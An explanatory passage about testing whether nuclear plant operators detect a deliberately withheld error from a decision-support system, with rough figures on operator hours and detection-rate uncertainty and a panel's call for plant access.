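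In a realistic test of overriding, researchers could withhold the most informative error until the operator relies on the system. They would then record whether the operator notices the error, which source the operator checks, what else the operator begins to doubt, and when the operator starts to trust the system again. They would also need to include surprising but correct advice, because otherwise they couldn't distinguish an expert from an operator who rejects everything unusual.

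Such a test takes a lot of operator time. If 20 operators practice for 50 hours each, that is 1,000 hours before the held-back error appears. If 10 of them then catch it, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 27% and 73%. Researchers could plant more errors for a more precise figure, but each one would make the operators more suspicious of the next. A developer can sensibly use short online studies to discard poor designs and save the long test for the one or two that remain. The panel admitted that nobody yet knew how to validate such systems properly, and it asked the nuclear industry to give researchers access to its plants and staff.
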